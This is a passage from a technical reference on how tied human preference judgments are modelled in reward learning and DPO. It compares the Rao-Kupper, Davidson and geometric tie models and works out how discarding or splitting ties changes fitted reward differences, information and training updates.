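| 4 | 0.948 | 0.006 | 0.046 | 0.776 | 0.014 | 0.210 |

The parameters were chosen so that both models give the same tie probability at Δ = 0. As Δ grows, ties become rare much faster in the Rao-Kupper model. For large differences, each extra unit of Δ divides its tie probability by about 2.7, but Davidson's by only about 1.6. At Δ = 4, where Bradley-Terry gives the better response a 98% chance of winning, the tie probability in Davidson's model is still one in five.

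The models also disagree about the judgments that are not ties. Davidson's model works like two separate steps. The first decides whether there will be a winner at all, with probability

P(decisive) = σ(log(exp(Δ/2) + exp(−Δ/2)) − log 2ν),

and the second decides who wins, with probability σ(Δ), exactly as in Bradley-Terry. The first step depends on the size of Δ but not on its sign. A tie is therefore evidence that the responses are close, but not about which is better.

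*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) presents a model with the same two steps for a different purpose. A language model compares pairs of texts, such as cover letters, and names the features on which they differ. The first step gives the probability that the language model mentions a feature, which rises with the size of the difference. The second gives the probability that it favors the first text. If it doesn't mention a feature, that counts as evidence that the texts are similar on it. Without the correction for the order of the texts, the formula is Davidson's with Δ in place of Δ/2 in the first step.

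The Rao-Kupper model doesn't separate in this way. Its odds among decisive judgments are

exp(Δ) · (θ exp(Δ) + 1) / (exp(Δ) + θ),

which always favor the better response more strongly than exp(Δ) does. With θ = 3 and Δ = 1, the better response wins 4.35 decisive judgments for each one it loses, compared with 2.72 under Bradley-Terry. The reason is that the worse response can win only if the noise overcomes both the true difference and the threshold. A judge who calls a tie when in doubt makes fewer mistakes in the remaining cases. Near Δ = 0, the logarithm of these odds is 2θ/(θ + 1) times Δ, or 1.5Δ for θ = 3. For large differences, it approaches Δ + α. Whether the decisive pairs in a dataset follow Bradley-Terry after someone discards the ties therefore depends on which model describes the annotators.

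This difference explains two rows in the first table of this reference, where 50 annotators preferred A, 30 preferred B and 20 called a tie. Davidson's estimate is log(50/30) = 0.51, which doesn't use the ties. The Rao-Kupper estimate compares each response's wins with all the other judgments, including ties. It is half the difference between log(50/50) and log(30/70), or 0.42. We could distinguish the two models by having the same people judge a second pair. If that pair's true difference were 2, the Rao-Kupper model with the θ fitted to the first pair would predict 9% ties, and the Davidson model with its fitted ν would predict 14%.

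When many pairs share one ν, ties do affect the rewards in Davidson's model, because a pair that ties unusually often must have a small Δ. Instead of fitting everything at once, *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025) recommends estimating the strengths first, then holding them fixed while estimating how prone the games are to draws. This keeps a wrong assumption about draws from distorting the estimated strengths. But if the assumption is right, the two-stage method loses some of the information about strength that draws contain.

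### What happens when the tie parameter is small

Both models become Bradley-Terry as their tie parameters shrink, and the likelihood they assign to a tie approaches a formula from the previous section.

In the Rao-Kupper model, a small threshold means that a tie happens only if the perceived difference lands in a narrow band of width 2α around zero. The probability is roughly the width of the band times the height of the noise curve at that point. For logistic noise, this height is σ(Δ)σ(−Δ), so

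P(tie) ≈ 2α · σ(Δ)σ(−Δ).

The factor 2α does not depend on the rewards, so the loss on a tie is −log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) plus a constant. Apart from the constant, this is the same as counting the tie as one full win for each response, as in the Breslow method.

In the Davidson model, exp(Δ/2) + exp(−Δ/2) equals 1/√(σ(Δ)σ(−Δ)). When ν is small, this sum makes up nearly all of D, so

P(tie) ≈ 2ν · √(σ(Δ)σ(−Δ)).

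The loss is now the splitting loss, −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ), plus a constant. A tie therefore counts as one win each if we assume the judge has a sharp threshold, and as half a win each if we assume the judge follows Luce's axiom.

Splitting differs from Davidson's model even when ties are rare. The limit describes only the loss on a tie, and Davidson's model also changes the loss on a win. It treats a decisive judgment as weak evidence that the responses differ, so the judgment pushes Δ away from zero slightly more than it would under Bradley-Terry. Let t be the probability of a tie, and suppose that Δ is positive. Each tie pulls Δ toward zero by (1 − t)(σ(Δ) − ½), and each decisive judgment adds a push of t(σ(Δ) − ½) away from zero. Since a share t of the judgments are ties and a share 1 − t are decisive, these effects cancel on average if Δ is correct. A smaller ν weakens each push but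 also makes ties rarer, so the two still cancel. Splitting keeps the pull from ties but omits the added push from decisive judgments that would balance it.

When ties are very rare, the choice of model matters little. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, fitted both models to the 2008 National Football League season, which had only one tied game. The estimated strengths of the 32 teams differed by at most 0.11 between the models. Yan added a small fraction of a win to each side of every matchup because Detroit had lost all its games and would otherwise have had no finite estimate. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* takes the similar view that splitting ties violates the model's assumptions but can work well for estimating strengths rather than probabilities.

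### Ties as events in the same interval

A third kind of model comes closest to survival data with coarse dates. Give each response a coin, with probability q₁ of heads for the first and q₂ for the second. Flip both coins together, round after round, until at least one lands heads. If only one does, that response wins. If both land heads in the same round, they tie. Rounds with two tails change nothing, so the probabilities are

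P(first wins) = q₁(1 − q₂) / (q₁ + q₂ − q₁q₂)

P(tie) = q₁q₂ / (q₁ + q₂ − q₁q₂).

Baker and Scarf (*Modifying Bradley-Terry and other ranking models to allow ties*, 2020) and Henderson (*Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties*, 2022) arrived at this model independently. The number of flips up to the first heads follows the geometric distribution. This is the discrete version of the exponential distribution, which describes waiting times in continuous time. Bradley-Terry can be derived from the exponential distribution. In survival analysis, each round corresponds to a time interval, and q is a subject's chance of having the event in that interval.

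As the intervals shrink toward zero, the values of q shrink in proportion, ties disappear, and the model becomes Bradley-Terry. Henderson proves that for longer rankings the limit is the Plackett-Luce model. When the intervals are short, the tie probability is about q₁q₂/(q₁ + q₂), the same expression we found in the previous section for event times rounded to short intervals.

Define the geometric model's reward as the log-odds of heads, r = log(q/(1 − q)). The probabilities of a win for the first response, a win for the second and a tie are then in the ratio exp(r₁) : exp(r₂) : exp(r₁ + r₂). The odds among decisive judgments are exp(Δ), as in Davidson's model and as Luce's axiom requires. But raising both rewards by the same amount makes a tie more likely, which doesn't happen in Davidson's model. Two equal responses tie with probability q/(2 − q), which is 5% for q = 0.1, 33% for q = 0.5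 and 82% for q = 0.9.

In this model, comparisons therefore provide evidence about the overall level of the reward, which they can't in Bradley-Terry. Henderson counts this as an advantage, since the data determine every parameter. For preference data, it is an advantage only if good answers tie more often than bad ones. That is plausible for short factual questions, where correct answers tend to be the same, but not if annotators also choose a tie when both answers are bad. Henderson describes a reversed version in which the response that needs more flips wins, so weak items tie most often, but neither version makes ties common for both strong and weak items. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) also lets ties depend on strength. Davidson's model avoids the issue by assuming that the overall level has no effect on ties. Henderson cites a proof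 by Baker and Scarf that, for pairs, Davidson's model is equivalent to the reversed geometric model under certain restrictions.

### More than two responses

Annotators sometimes see several responses at once, and more than two can tie. Firth and colleagues' Davidson-Luce model extends Davidson's model to this case. A response wins outright with probability proportional to its weight. Several responses tie for first with probability proportional to the geometric mean of their weights, multiplied by a parameter δ₂ for two-way ties, δ₃ for three-way ties, and so on. With two responses, this is Davidson's model with δ₂ = 2ν.

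A comparison of three responses has seven possible outcomes: three single winners, three two-way ties and one three-way tie. Suppose A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1, the same weights as the three patients earlier, and both tie parameters equal 1. Then A wins alone with probability 0.22, A and B tie for first place with probability 0.18, and all three tie with probability 0.14.

The extension keeps the main properties of the original model. Among outcomes with a single winner, the odds between any two responses are still the ratio of their weights. The fit uses only the number of ties of each size and each response's win total from the data, counting a two-way tie as half a win and a three-way tie as a third. The model still differs from splitting ties into fractional wins, because the fit matches these totals to predictions that include ties.

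For a full ranking, researchers apply Davidson-Luce stage by stage, as in Plackett-Luce. The number of possible outcomes at a stage grows quickly, from seven with three responses to 15 with four and 1,023 with ten. Henderson reports that ties among more than four items may be impractical to fit. The geometric model has a simple formula for rankings of any length and needs fewer parameters (four for four responses, compared with six for Davidson-Luce), but it depends on the assumption about levels. Both models can predict how often future comparisons will tie, while Plackett-Luce with an approximate correction for ties cannot.

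### What a single tie parameter assumes

The standard versions of the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models have one tie parameter for an entire dataset. This assumes that readiness to call a tie doesn't vary across annotators or prompts. It also assumes that only the reward difference Δ matters, so two brief correct answers should tie as often as two long essays if both pairs have the same Δ.

If annotators differ in how readily they call ties, a model with a single ν misstates how strongly each tie suggests that the responses are equal. Suppose two annotators follow Davidson's model, but a decisive one ties equal responses 20% of the time and a hesitant one does so 80% of the time. A tie from the decisive annotator is 1.43 times as likely when the responses are equal as when Δ = 2. For the hesitant annotator, who would probably call a tie even at Δ = 2, the ratio is only 1.11. A shared ν = 1 gives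 a ratio of 1.27 for both, which is too low for the decisive annotator and too high for the hesitant one.

Differences between prompts cause a similar error. If people call ties more readily on some type of question, perhaps because they can't check the answers, a model with a shared tie parameter fits the extra ties by making the reward differences smaller. It then gives answers to these questions nearly equal rewards, even though the annotators may have been unsure which was better.

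Researchers can loosen the assumption by adding parameters. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, found a single tie parameter inadequate for votes between chatbots. Giving every pair its own parameter risked overfitting, so they made each pair's parameter the sum of one contribution from each chatbot. They rejected multiplying the contributions because a chatbot with a low value would then suppress ties against every opponent. Arnaudo and colleagues gave each feature its own baseline for how readily the judge mentions it. A reward model could similarly have a separate tie parameter for each annotator or type of prompt.

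If every pair of responses had its own parameter in Davidson's model, that parameter would account for all of the pair's ties, and Δ would depend only on the decisive judgments, as if the ties had been discarded. The Rao-Kupper model has the same problem when each pair has only one judgment, as in many preference datasets, because a large enough threshold makes a single tie almost certain whatever the value of Δ. In these cases, a tie provides information about the rewards only if its parameter is shared with other comparisons or, as in Chen and colleagues' work, fixed in advance.

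## Theory: what discarding and splitting ties do to reward scale and information

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which has no outcome for ties, so developers usually discard or split tied judgments. If annotators behave as the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model describes, the fitted reward differences can then be too large or too small, however much data there is. The size of the error depends on which model describes the annotators and on how often they call equally good responses a tie.

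### The fitted difference for one pair

Suppose a very large number of annotators judge the same pair. Let P₁ be the share who prefer the first response, P₂ the share who prefer the second, and T the share who call a tie. For a single pair, Bradley-Terry fits best when Δ is the logarithm of the odds of winning, so

- discarding gives log(P₁ / P₂)
- splitting gives log((P₁ + T/2) / (P₂ + T/2)).

If the true difference is 1 and annotators call equal responses a tie half the time (θ = 3 or ν = 1), the Rao-Kupper model predicts that 47.5% prefer the first response, 10.9% prefer the second and 41.5% call a tie. Discarding ties leaves 4.35 wins for each loss, which gives a fitted difference of 1.47. Splitting them gives 68.3% against 31.7%, for a fitted difference of 0.77. The table adds the Davidson model and some other treatments.

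| Treatment | Rao-Kupper judges (θ = 3) | Davidson judges (ν = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Split (half a win each) | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Force a choice by coin flip | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Count a full win for each (Breslow, Efron) | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Force a choice, all ties to the better response | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Force a choice, all ties to the worse response | −0.10 | −0.46 |

Only discarding with Davidson judges gives the right answer. It does so for any ν, because their decisive judgments follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

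As before, breaking ties by coin flip gives the same result on average as splitting them, because each response wins half of the ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) assumes that in ordinary datasets without a tie option, annotators chose at random whenever they would have called a tie. Coin flips give the fitted difference a higher variance than splitting does, by a factor of 2 with Davidson judges and ν = 1, and by a factor of 1.9 with the Rao-Kupper judges in the table. A developer who forces random choices therefore needs about twice as many judgments for the same precision as one who collects ties and splits them.

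The last two rows show what can happen if annotators break ties by a cue such as length. In the Rao-Kupper model, giving every tie to one response shifts the fitted difference in its favor by exactly log θ, which is 1.10 here. If the longer response always wins ties, it gets 1.10 of extra reward for its length, so a shorter response that is better by 1 gets a slightly lower reward than the longer one.

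### Small and large differences

When Δ is close to zero, each treatment multiplies it by a constant. These constants are simplest to write in terms of t₀, the probability that two equal responses tie. In the Rao-Kupper model, t₀ equals (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), and in Davidson's it equals ν/(1 + ν).

| Treatment | Rao-Kupper judges | Davidson judges |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | 2θ/(1 + θ) = 1 + t₀ | 1 |
| Split | 4θ/(1 + θ)² = 1 − t₀² | 1/(1 + ν) = 1 − t₀ |

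If judges follow the Rao-Kupper model and call equally good responses a tie 20% of the time, discarding ties makes small reward differences 20% too large, and splitting ties makes them 4% too small. At the same tie rate under the Davidson model, discarding ties leaves small reward differences unchanged, and splitting ties makes them 20% too small. Neither treatment is safer in general, but both cause only small errors when ties are rare.

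The two models differ more when the true difference Δ is large. Rao-Kupper judges almost never tie very unequal responses, so the error levels off. Discarding ties adds at most log θ to the fitted difference. With θ = 3 and a true difference of 4, discarding gives a fitted difference of 5.05 and splitting gives 3.51. Davidson judges still tie fairly often at that distance, so the error from splitting keeps growing as Δ increases. Once Δ is large, each extra unit adds only about half a unit to the fitted difference, whatever the value of ν.

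With ν = 1, splitting halves every difference exactly, and the reason comes from chess. The Elo system rates players from their results and scores a draw as half a win. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, asked which probability model would justify this score. They found that it was Davidson's with ν = 1, apart from a change of scale. In that case the probabilities are

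P₁ = σ(Δ/2)², P₂ = σ(−Δ/2)², T = 2σ(Δ/2)σ(−Δ/2).

These are the probabilities for two independent Bradley-Terry judges who each perceive half the true difference and report a tie when they disagree. Splitting ties counts both judges' votes, while breaking ties by coin flip keeps only one and so doubles the variance. Fitting Bradley-Terry to data with split ties and then doubling every fitted difference therefore gives the same result as fitting Davidson's model with ν = 1, the value that Chen and colleagues chose.

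Doubling is a mistake if the true ν is much smaller than 1. In the first example of this reference, with 50 judgments for A, 30 for B and 20 ties, doubling the split estimate of 0.41 gives 0.81, while estimating ν from the data gives 0.51. Doubling assumes that equal responses tie half the time, so the shortage of ties inflates the estimated difference. Szczecinski and Djebbi describe the same mismatch in football. Elo's half-point for a draw implies that equal teams draw half their games, but only about a quarter of English Premier League games over ten seasons were draws, which suggests a ν of about 0.35. Forecasts that used ν = 1 were poor. Keeping the Elo ratings but forecasting with ν = 0.5 worked nearly as well as refitting the ratings with a smaller ν.

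*Drawn Games and Tied Pools* compares two matches that have the same score when draws count as half-wins. In the first, one player wins 48 games and loses 24. In the second, the result is 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws, which also scores 48 to 24. Splitting draws therefore gives a log-strength difference of log 2, or 0.69, for both matches. Davidson's model gives 0.69 for the first and log 4, or 1.39, for the second. The paper calls this undesirable because the same score should not imply different strengths. But the second match fits ν = 1 exactly, so if the players follow Davidson's model, 1.39 is correct and splitting draws gives only half the true difference.

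### The Liu, Ge and Zhu theorem

Liu and colleagues worked out the error from random forced choices, and hence from splitting, when judges follow the Rao-Kupper model. Splitting adds T/2 to both shares, so it leaves P₁ − P₂ unchanged. Setting this equal to the same difference under Bradley-Terry, σ(Δ̂) − σ(−Δ̂), gives the fitted difference

Δ̂ = Δ + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)exp(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−Δ))].

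The added term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so it shrinks the difference. Its size stays below log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.51 for θ = 3 and 0.96 for θ = 5. This bound depends on the Rao-Kupper model. If judges follow the Davidson model instead, the shrinkage has no upper limit.

To show that the error matters in practice, Liu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference dataset. The average fitted difference was between −0.6 and 2.94 for 83.6% of the pairs. With θ = 3, the formula removes 25% of a difference near zero and 16% of a difference of 2.94.

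The formula is correct for a single pair, but the theorem applies it to every pair of responses at once. That requires a reward function whose differences match all the distorted values, and in general none exists. Suppose A is better than B by 1, and B is better than C by 1. With θ = 3, the formula gives 0.77 for each of these pairs. Each response has a single reward, so the difference between A and C must be the sum of the two, 1.54. But the formula gives 1.61 for A against C, where the true difference is 2. The published proof shows that a reward matching every pair would fit better than any other reward, but it doesn't show that such a reward exists.

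The Bradley-Terry fit is then a compromise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this fit when the data are unlimited and each response can have any reward. The fit matches each response's average win rate against the others, counting a tie as half a win, and ranks the responses by that average, as the Borda voting rule does. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the fitted differences are 0.79, 0.79 and 1.58. The order is right, and each difference is within 0.04 of the formula's value.

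The theorem is therefore a good approximation here, but it gets worse as ties become more common. With θ = 10, where equal responses tie 82% of the time, the formula gives 0.36 for each step, or 0.72 in total, but 0.88 for A against C. The conflict can't arise when each prompt has only one pair of responses and each response has its own free reward. It also can't arise when the distortion multiplies every difference by the same number, as splitting does for Davidson judges with ν = 1.

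Liu and colleagues also propose a correction for datasets without ties. At each training step, their algorithm treats the current reward difference as the shrunken Δ̂, solves the formula for the true Δ, and puts that larger value into the Bradley-Terry loss. As printed, the correction works in the wrong direction. With θ = 3 and a true difference of 1, the training labels have log-odds of 0.77, so the loss is lowest when the enlarged value is 0.77. This corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.58, which is further from 1 than without the correction. To recover the true difference, the algorithm should apply the shrinkage to the current difference before computing the loss, which is the same as using P₁ + T/2 from the Rao-Kupper model as the probability of a win. This also solves the problem with three responses, because the rewards no longer have to match the distorted differences.

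### When the scale matters

The best policy depends only on Δ/β, the reward difference divided by the strength of the KL penalty, so multiplying every difference by the same factor has no effect if β is multiplied by that factor too. With Davidson judges and ν = 1, a developer who splits ties can therefore halve β. Someone who chooses β by trying several values may make this correction without noticing.

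If β stays the same, the error changes what the language model learns. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a sampling method that in effect multiplies the reward by a constant but leaves the KL penalty unchanged. Changing the learning rate can't undo this. In the paper's experiment, with a constant above 1, the original objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell. With a constant below 1, training leveled off at a much lower reward.

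The same applies to DPO. According to Chen and colleagues, an ideal DPO policy multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by (γ/(1 − γ))^(1/β), where γ is the probability that the first response wins. The reward margin is then log(γ/(1 − γ)), the same fitted difference as in the first table of this section. (The paper prints an extra factor of β in its formula for the margin, which doesn't follow from its formula for the policy.)

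No single β can correct a distortion that varies with the size of the reward difference. With Rao-Kupper judges and θ = 3, a developer who discards ties could raise β by 47% to correct differences of 1, but a true difference of 4 would then act like 3.43. If the developer splits ties instead, the β that corrects differences of 1 makes a true difference of 4 act like 4.57. These errors are moderate, and they don't change the order of the responses.

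Differences between annotators can do more damage. The decisive annotator ties equal responses 20% of the time, and the hesitant one 80%. For a true difference of 1 under Davidson's model, splitting gives an estimate of 0.80 from the decisive annotator's judgments and 0.20 from the hesitant one's, so two equally clear improvements can get very different rewards depending on who judged them. Discarding gives 1.00 for both annotators under Davidson's model, but 1.19 and 1.78 under the Rao-Kupper model. Differences between prompts have the same effect. If people tie more often on medical questions than on poems, splitting keeps the language model closer to its reference on the medical questions, even where the true differences are just as large.

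All these calculations assume that judges sometimes choose the worse response. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study data in which the response with the higher underlying score always wins. No finite reward gap then fits best, so the fitted scale depends on the limits the developer places on the reward model. One of their cases pairs the best of several responses with a random one of the rest, as the Zephyr developers did with GPT-4's scores. Discarding the ties from such data leaves labels that give the order of the responses but not the size of the differences. Splitting the ties would still pull tied responses toward equal rewards.

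### How much information discarding loses

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine a parameter. If each judgment provides information I about Δ, the best estimate from n judgments has a standard error of about 1/√(nI). For Davidson judges with ν = 1, and with that value known, the information per judgment is

- with ties: ½ σ(Δ/2)σ(−Δ/2)
- after discarding: (1 − T) σ(Δ)σ(−Δ).

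The second formula is the share of decisive judgments times the information in a Bradley-Terry comparison. The table compares the share of judgments that discarding ties removes with the share of information it loses. It also gives both figures for Rao-Kupper judges with a known θ of 3.

| True Δ | Davidson: judgments removed | Davidson: information lost | Rao-Kupper: judgments removed | Rao-Kupper: information lost |
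|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 47% | 11% | 42% | 35% |
| 2 | 39% | 35% | 25% | 70% |
| 4 | 21% | 73% | 5% | 87% |

As Δ grows, discarding ties removes fewer judgments but loses more of the information. When the responses are equal, it removes half of the judgments without losing any information.

A tie limits the size of a difference but doesn't show its direction, since both models give it the same probability at Δ = 1 as at Δ = −1. Likewise, in the two-step model of Arnaudo and colleagues, the first step gives no information about a small change in the difference when the two texts are equal. When the responses are nearly equal, estimating Δ mostly means finding its direction, and only decisive judgments help with that.

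When one response is clearly better, comparisons soon show which one, and the remaining question is how much better it is. Suppose 100 Davidson judges compare two responses with a true difference of 4. On average, about 78 prefer the better response, one prefers the worse and 21 call a tie. If the ties are discarded, the estimated difference depends almost entirely on the one vote for the worse response. With two such votes, the estimate would be about 3.7, and with none, it would have no finite value. The 21 ties are much stronger evidence of the size of the difference, because a difference of 8 would produce only three or four. Rao-Kupper judges tie unequal responses less often, so each of their ties is even stronger evidence against a large difference, and discarding ties loses more information.

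Splitting keeps this information if the judges follow Davidson's model with a known ν. The win totals, with each tie counted as half a win, are then enough to fit the model, as Firth and colleagues describe. For such judges with ν = 1, splitting therefore halves the scale without losing any information, while discarding loses information but leaves the scale unchanged.

The advantage of keeping ties shrinks when ν is uncertain. With only one pair and an unknown ν, Davidson's estimate of Δ doesn't use the ties at all, so discarding them loses no information about Δ. The losses in the table are therefore upper bounds for Davidson judges. Actual losses come close to these bounds only if many comparisons share the same ν and together determine it well.

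## Theory: what a tied pair does to the DPO update

The fitted differences in the previous section show where training would end with unlimited data and time. DPO runs often make only a few passes over the data and stop well before that point, so the effect of a tied pair on the language model at each step also matters.

### A tie recorded as a win

The DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(m), where m is the reward margin of the listed winner over the listed loser. A gradient step changes the model's weights in the direction

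βσ(−m) · [∇ log π(winner) − ∇ log π(loser)].

The bracket is the direction that raises the winner's log-probability fastest relative to the loser's, and βσ(−m) scales the step. Guo and colleagues point out that this factor is always positive. The value of σ(−m) falls from 0.50 at a margin of 0 to 0.27 at 1 and 0.12 at 2, but it never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the margin up even when the two responses are equally good.

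DPO usually starts with the policy identical to the reference model, which makes every margin zero. A tie recorded as a win then gets the same weight as a clear win. Later passes over the tied pair update the policy in the same direction, but with less weight. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 on the de Valois pair would multiply the reference model's odds in favor of the response with the confidence line by exp(10), or about 22,000.

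### Winners chosen by coin flip

Suppose the pipeline flips a coin to pick the winner of each tie, and the model currently favors response A by a margin m. If the coin picks A, the update pushes the margin away from zero with weight σ(−m). If it picks B, the update pushes toward zero with weight σ(m). The average pull toward zero, leaving out β, is

½[σ(m) − σ(−m)] = ½ tanh(m/2).

At a margin of 1, the two pushes are 0.27 away from zero and 0.73 toward it, so the average pull is 0.23 toward zero. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) derives the same expression as the gradient of the half-label loss. This gradient is zero at zero margin, is about m/4 for small margins, and levels off at ½ for large ones.

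The pushes therefore cancel only on average, and only when the margin is zero. Any single update at zero margin still has a weight of ½. Most datasets also contain only one label per pair, which training repeats on every pass, so all the pushes on that pair go in the same direction. Only pushes on other pairs whose responses differ in similar ways can cancel them. A large network that memorizes individual pairs can still learn the random labels. A half-label avoids this noise, as does listing the pair twice with each response winning once. The forum post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* mentions the second option as "two-way labels".

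Random labels on ties teach no preference on average, but they do push the model's margin between the tied responses toward zero. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) analyzes a simplified policy whose preferences depend on a weighted sum of each response's features. Some features affect quality. Others, such as length, are spurious, meaning that they may correlate with winning in the training data without making a response better. The paper adds ties between responses that match in quality and differ only in spurious features. For a small margin m, the average loss on such a tie is about log 2 + m²/8, which penalizes the squared margin. Since only spurious features contribute to that margin, the penalty shrinks their weights.

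The size of the effect depends on the share of ties and on how much the spurious features vary in them. If 25% of the pairs are ties and the spurious features vary equally in tied and untied pairs, the spurious weights shrink to at most 75% of their former size. If the features have five times the variance in the ties, the limit is 37.5%. These figures hold only for small margins and for spurious features that vary equally in every direction. They also require random labels, since labels that consistently follow a cue such as length would add the bias described earlier.

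Because the average pull is zero at zero margin, ties mostly counteract margins that other pairs have created. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues therefore train on decisive pairs first and then add the ties with the largest absolute margins. If the spurious differences follow a bell curve, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m · tanh(m/2), so a tie with a margin of 4 has about eight times the expected benefit of a tie with a margin of 1. Individual ties can still do harm, because when a tie changes some spurious weights, DPO adjusts the other weights in response, and the model can end up relying more on spurious features.

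### Keeping the reference model's odds

The previous section gave the ideal DPO policy, which multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by (γ/(1 − γ))^(1/β), where γ is the true probability that the first response wins. Chen and colleagues take this result from a 2024 paper by Angelica Chen and others and apply it to ties. If γ is 0.5, the factor is 1, so the trained model should keep the reference model's odds for that pair.

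When two responses tie, the ideal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model, so they need not become equally likely. A one-sentence answer usually has a far higher probability than any particular paragraph because it contains fewer words. If the reference model gives the sentence a million times the probability of the paragraph and annotators find the two equally good, the ideal policy keeps the ratio at a million to one.

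Chen and colleagues use this to explain why adding ties to DPO kept their models closer to the reference model. The DPO loss has no separate penalty for moving away from the reference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) notes that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. A tie adds a direct pull toward the reference odds. Because all pairs share the same network, that pull also limits changes in the odds for other pairs whose responses differ in similar ways. The pull is more selective than a KL penalty, though, because the model can still make both tied responses more likely as long as the odds between them stay the same.

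The argument assumes that γ is 0.5, which depends on how the pairs were labeled as well as on the responses. In Chen and colleagues' translation data, a tied pair was two translations with almost the same automatic quality score, and the one with the slightly higher score was listed as the winner. For a model that could predict those scores perfectly, γ would be 1, and training would push the margin past zero. The regularization therefore depends on the model being unable to predict which response is the listed winner. This seems to have been the case, since the margins on tied pairs hardly rose during training.

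### DPO with a third outcome

Chen and colleagues also gave DPO an explicit outcome for ties by replacing Bradley-Terry with the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models. They call the results DPO-RK and DPO-D. The losses are the negative logarithms of the probabilities given earlier, with the reward margin m in place of Δ:

- DPO-RK, decisive pair: −log σ(m − α)
- DPO-RK, tie: −log σ(m − α) − log σ(−m − α) − log(θ² − 1)
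- DPO-D, decisive pair: log(1 + exp(−m) + 2ν exp(−m/2))
- DPO-D, tie: log(exp(m/2) + exp(−m/2) + 2ν) − log 2ν

Guo and colleagues' method, TODO, has the same loss as DPO-RK. They set α to 0.5 in their main experiments, which corresponds to θ = 1.65, while Chen and colleagues used θ = 3.

Differentiating the tie losses with respect to m gives the pull toward zero:

- DPO-RK: σ(α + m) − σ(α − m)
- DPO-D: ½ · (exp(m/2) − exp(−m/2)) / (exp(m/2) + exp(−m/2) + 2ν)

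Both are zero when the margin is zero and change sign with it, so training on a tie always weakens the model's preference, whichever response it favors. The table compares them with the other treatments, again leaving out β. A negative number means the update pushes the margin away from zero.

| Treatment of the tie | Pull at m = 1 | at m = 2 | at m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win for the response the model favors | −0.27 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
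| Win for the other response | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Half-label, or coin flip on average | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| One win each | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| DPO-RK, θ = 3 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| TODO, α = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| DPO-D, ν = 1 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

When the margin is small, a tied pair pulls it toward zero three times as hard under DPO-RK with θ = 3 as under DPO-D with ν = 1, although both assume that equal responses tie half the time. This is because a tie is stronger evidence of closeness in the Rao-Kupper model, as the previous section noted. Raising either tie parameter weakens the pull at any given margin. Lowering it moves each method toward the limit given in the earlier comparison of the models, which is one win for each response in DPO-RK and the half-label in DPO-D.

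A stronger pull isn't necessarily better, since the final margin also depends on how hard the decisive pairs push. For example, by the previous section's formulas, the losses of DPO-D with ν = 1 are exactly twice those of ordinary DPO with half-labels and half the β, apart from a constant. The factor of two acts like a higher learning rate, and optimizers that rescale gradients, such as the one Chen and colleagues used, largely cancel it. A developer who already tries several values of β therefore gains almost nothing by using DPO-D with ν = 1 instead of half-labels.

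### The offset in DPO-RK

On decisive pairs, DPO-RK is ordinary DPO with a constant α subtracted from the margin m, so the weight of the update becomes σ(α − m). For θ = 3, the weight is 0.75 at zero margin and 0.52 at a margin of 1, compared with 0.50 and 0.27 in DPO. It stays above 0.50 until the winner leads by α.

Other methods use such an offset without reference to ties. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed offset DPO in 2024, in which the offset can vary with how much better the winner is. Chen and colleagues note that with a fixed offset, this method is identical to DPO-RK on decisive pairs. SimPO also subtracts a fixed margin, according to Raheja and Pochhi, but it has no reference model and divides each log-probability by the response's length. A zero margin in SimPO therefore doesn't mean that the policy keeps the reference model's odds.

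If DPO-RK or TODO beats DPO, the offset alone could be the reason. Guo and colleagues found that TODO outperformed DPO on most benchmarks even when the training data contained no ties, so those gains can't have come from ties. To measure what ties contribute, an experiment has to keep the loss and α fixed and vary only whether the training data includes tied pairs.

The offset also changes the reward scale, so a comparison at a single β can be misleading. Suppose decisive judgments follow Bradley-Terry with a true difference of 1. With θ = 3, the offset loss fits a margin of 1.73, which moves the policy further from the reference, much as a lower β would.

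Using the offset without the ties is also a mistake if annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model. With θ = 3 and a true difference of 1, ordinary DPO on the decisive pairs fits a difference of 1.47, as in the previous section, and adding the offset raises this to 2.35. DPO-RK recovers the true value of 1 only when it includes the ties, because they lower the fitted difference enough to balance the increase from the offset.

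### Choosing the tie parameter

Chen and colleagues kept θ = 3 and ν = 1 throughout. They suggest that a grid search, or an estimate from data with known tie probabilities, could give better values.

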